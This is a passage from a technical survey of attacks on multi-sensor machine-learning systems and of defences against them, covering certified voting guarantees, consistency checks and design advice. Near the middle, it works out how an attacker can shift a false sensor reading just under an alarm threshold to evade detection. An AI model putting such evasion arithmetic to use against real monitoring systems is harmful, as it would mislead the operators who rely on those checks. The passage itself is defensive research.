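| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 85.3% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 84.6% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that separating the features loses any information about how features in different groups interact. The separation also gives an attacker much less reason to estimate hidden readings, because those readings no longer affect how an altered feature changes its own model's vote.

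A guarantee against 12 altered pixels is of little use if the attacker controls a device that supplies thousands of numbers. The operator can solve this by giving each device its own model, so that a compromised device changes only one vote. In the wearable system, a vote among three devices would be safe against one compromised device only when all three models were right before the attack. Separate networks for the ankle, wrist and chest recognised 97, 92 and 84 per cent of activities on average, so the guarantee would hold between 73 and 84 per cent of the time.

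### Guarantees against smaller changes

Some guarantees apply only if the attacker alters a small part of each source. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) classifies many random samples of the input and takes a vote. To recognise emotions from recordings with 108 images and 79,380 pieces of sound, it keeps 5 images and 1,000 pieces of sound in each sample. If the attacker alters eight of each, about 61 per cent of the samples contain no altered data.

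At that level, the method guaranteed the right answer for more than 40 per cent of the test recordings. With ten of each altered, it guaranteed none, partly because Wang and colleagues used only 100 samples per recording. With that many altered, the guarantee requires the leading class to be about 93 percentage points ahead, but even a unanimous vote of 100 samples cannot establish a lead of more than 87 points at their level of confidence. More samples could help, but no number of samples would protect against an attacker who replaces every image.

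*SAGG* (2026) gives a guarantee for an attacker who can alter all of one source, but only slightly. The prediction is safe as long as the size of the change stays below

$$\frac{\Delta}{2L_v}$$

where $\Delta$ is the lead of the right class and $L_v$ limits how quickly the attacked source can change the scores. This applies only if the model processes each source separately and then adds up their contributions with fixed weights. For organisations that combine the outputs of their models, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) notes that robustness to corrupted contributions has received little attention.

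### Making the false readings agree

An attacker who knows that the operator compares sensors can use an estimator to choose false readings that fit the untouched ones. In the tank, false readings of 500 and 53 centimetres both lead to a middle value of 52, but the 500 would stand out while the 53 looks ordinary. The estimator makes the attack harder to notice but does not let the attacker raise the level any further.

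Some systems rely on a consistency check instead of a strict limit. Suppose the operator predicts the compromised sensor's reading from the others and an alarm sounds if the reported value differs from that prediction by more than 3 units. An attacker who sees all the sensors can calculate the prediction and add 3 units every time without triggering it. An attacker who has to estimate the prediction, with a typical error of 1 unit, must add less. If the errors are normally distributed, a shift of $3 - 1.645 \times 1$, or about 1.36 units, avoids the alarm 95 per cent of the time.

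Hiding the untouched readings therefore more than halves the undetected shift in this example. If the attacker's estimates had a typical error of 0.3 units, however, the attacker could add about 2.5 units undetected. Secrecy can make a consistency check stricter, but an attacker with a better estimator can recover most of the lost shift. The physics-constrained attack on the power grid showed how far false readings from a few sensors can distort the operator's view of the grid while evading most checks.

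Having to match the unaltered sensors also limits what the attacker can achieve. The attacker must choose a false result consistent with those sensors' readings, or wait until the true situation is ambiguous. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a method that compares many estimates of a system's state. To mislead it, the attacker must make at least $q-s$ estimates agree on a false value, where $q$ is the number of sensors and $s$ the number attacked. If two of ten sensors are compromised, that is at least eight estimates.

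The operator can still classify the situation from the untouched sensors alone, because false readings from the other sensors cannot affect that classification. Detectors can also remain useful when attackers design their inputs to evade them. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for systems that recognise objects from colour and depth images. The detector improved performance even against such attacks, and by more than training the system on altered images did.

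All these checks assume that some sensors remain untouched, and an attacker can violate that assumption without breaking into any device. Khan and colleagues describe objects that interfere with a car's camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so the sensors agree because they all observe the same misleading object. They also describe LiDAR attacks that create false objects consistent with the camera image.

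### What a designer can do

A designer who can protect only some of the sensors can use criticality to decide which to protect first. In the wearable system, authenticating the ankle device's messages would make it harder to pass off walking as climbing stairs, while protecting the wrist device would help more against attacks involving sitting and standing. Authentication does not help if the attacker controls the device itself, so critical sensors also need secure software and protection from physical tampering.

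The sensors that the attacker cannot alter should provide independent evidence. Three cameras with the same software may share a weakness, and a bright light could blind them all. A radar or a pressure sensor is less likely to fail for the same reason, but the model has to give its readings enough weight. Designers can test this by replacing one sensor's readings with arbitrary values and checking whether the others still determine the result.

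*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes research in which training models to resist attacks on one source made them more vulnerable to attacks on another. Designers therefore need to test every group of sensors that one attacker could control, including any they have not specifically defended.

The attacker in these tests should know about every check and be able to read all the sensors but alter only one group of them. Repeating the test with an attacker who has to estimate the other readings shows how much protection secrecy adds. If the system is safe only in the second test, its safety depends on how well the attacker can predict the hidden readings.
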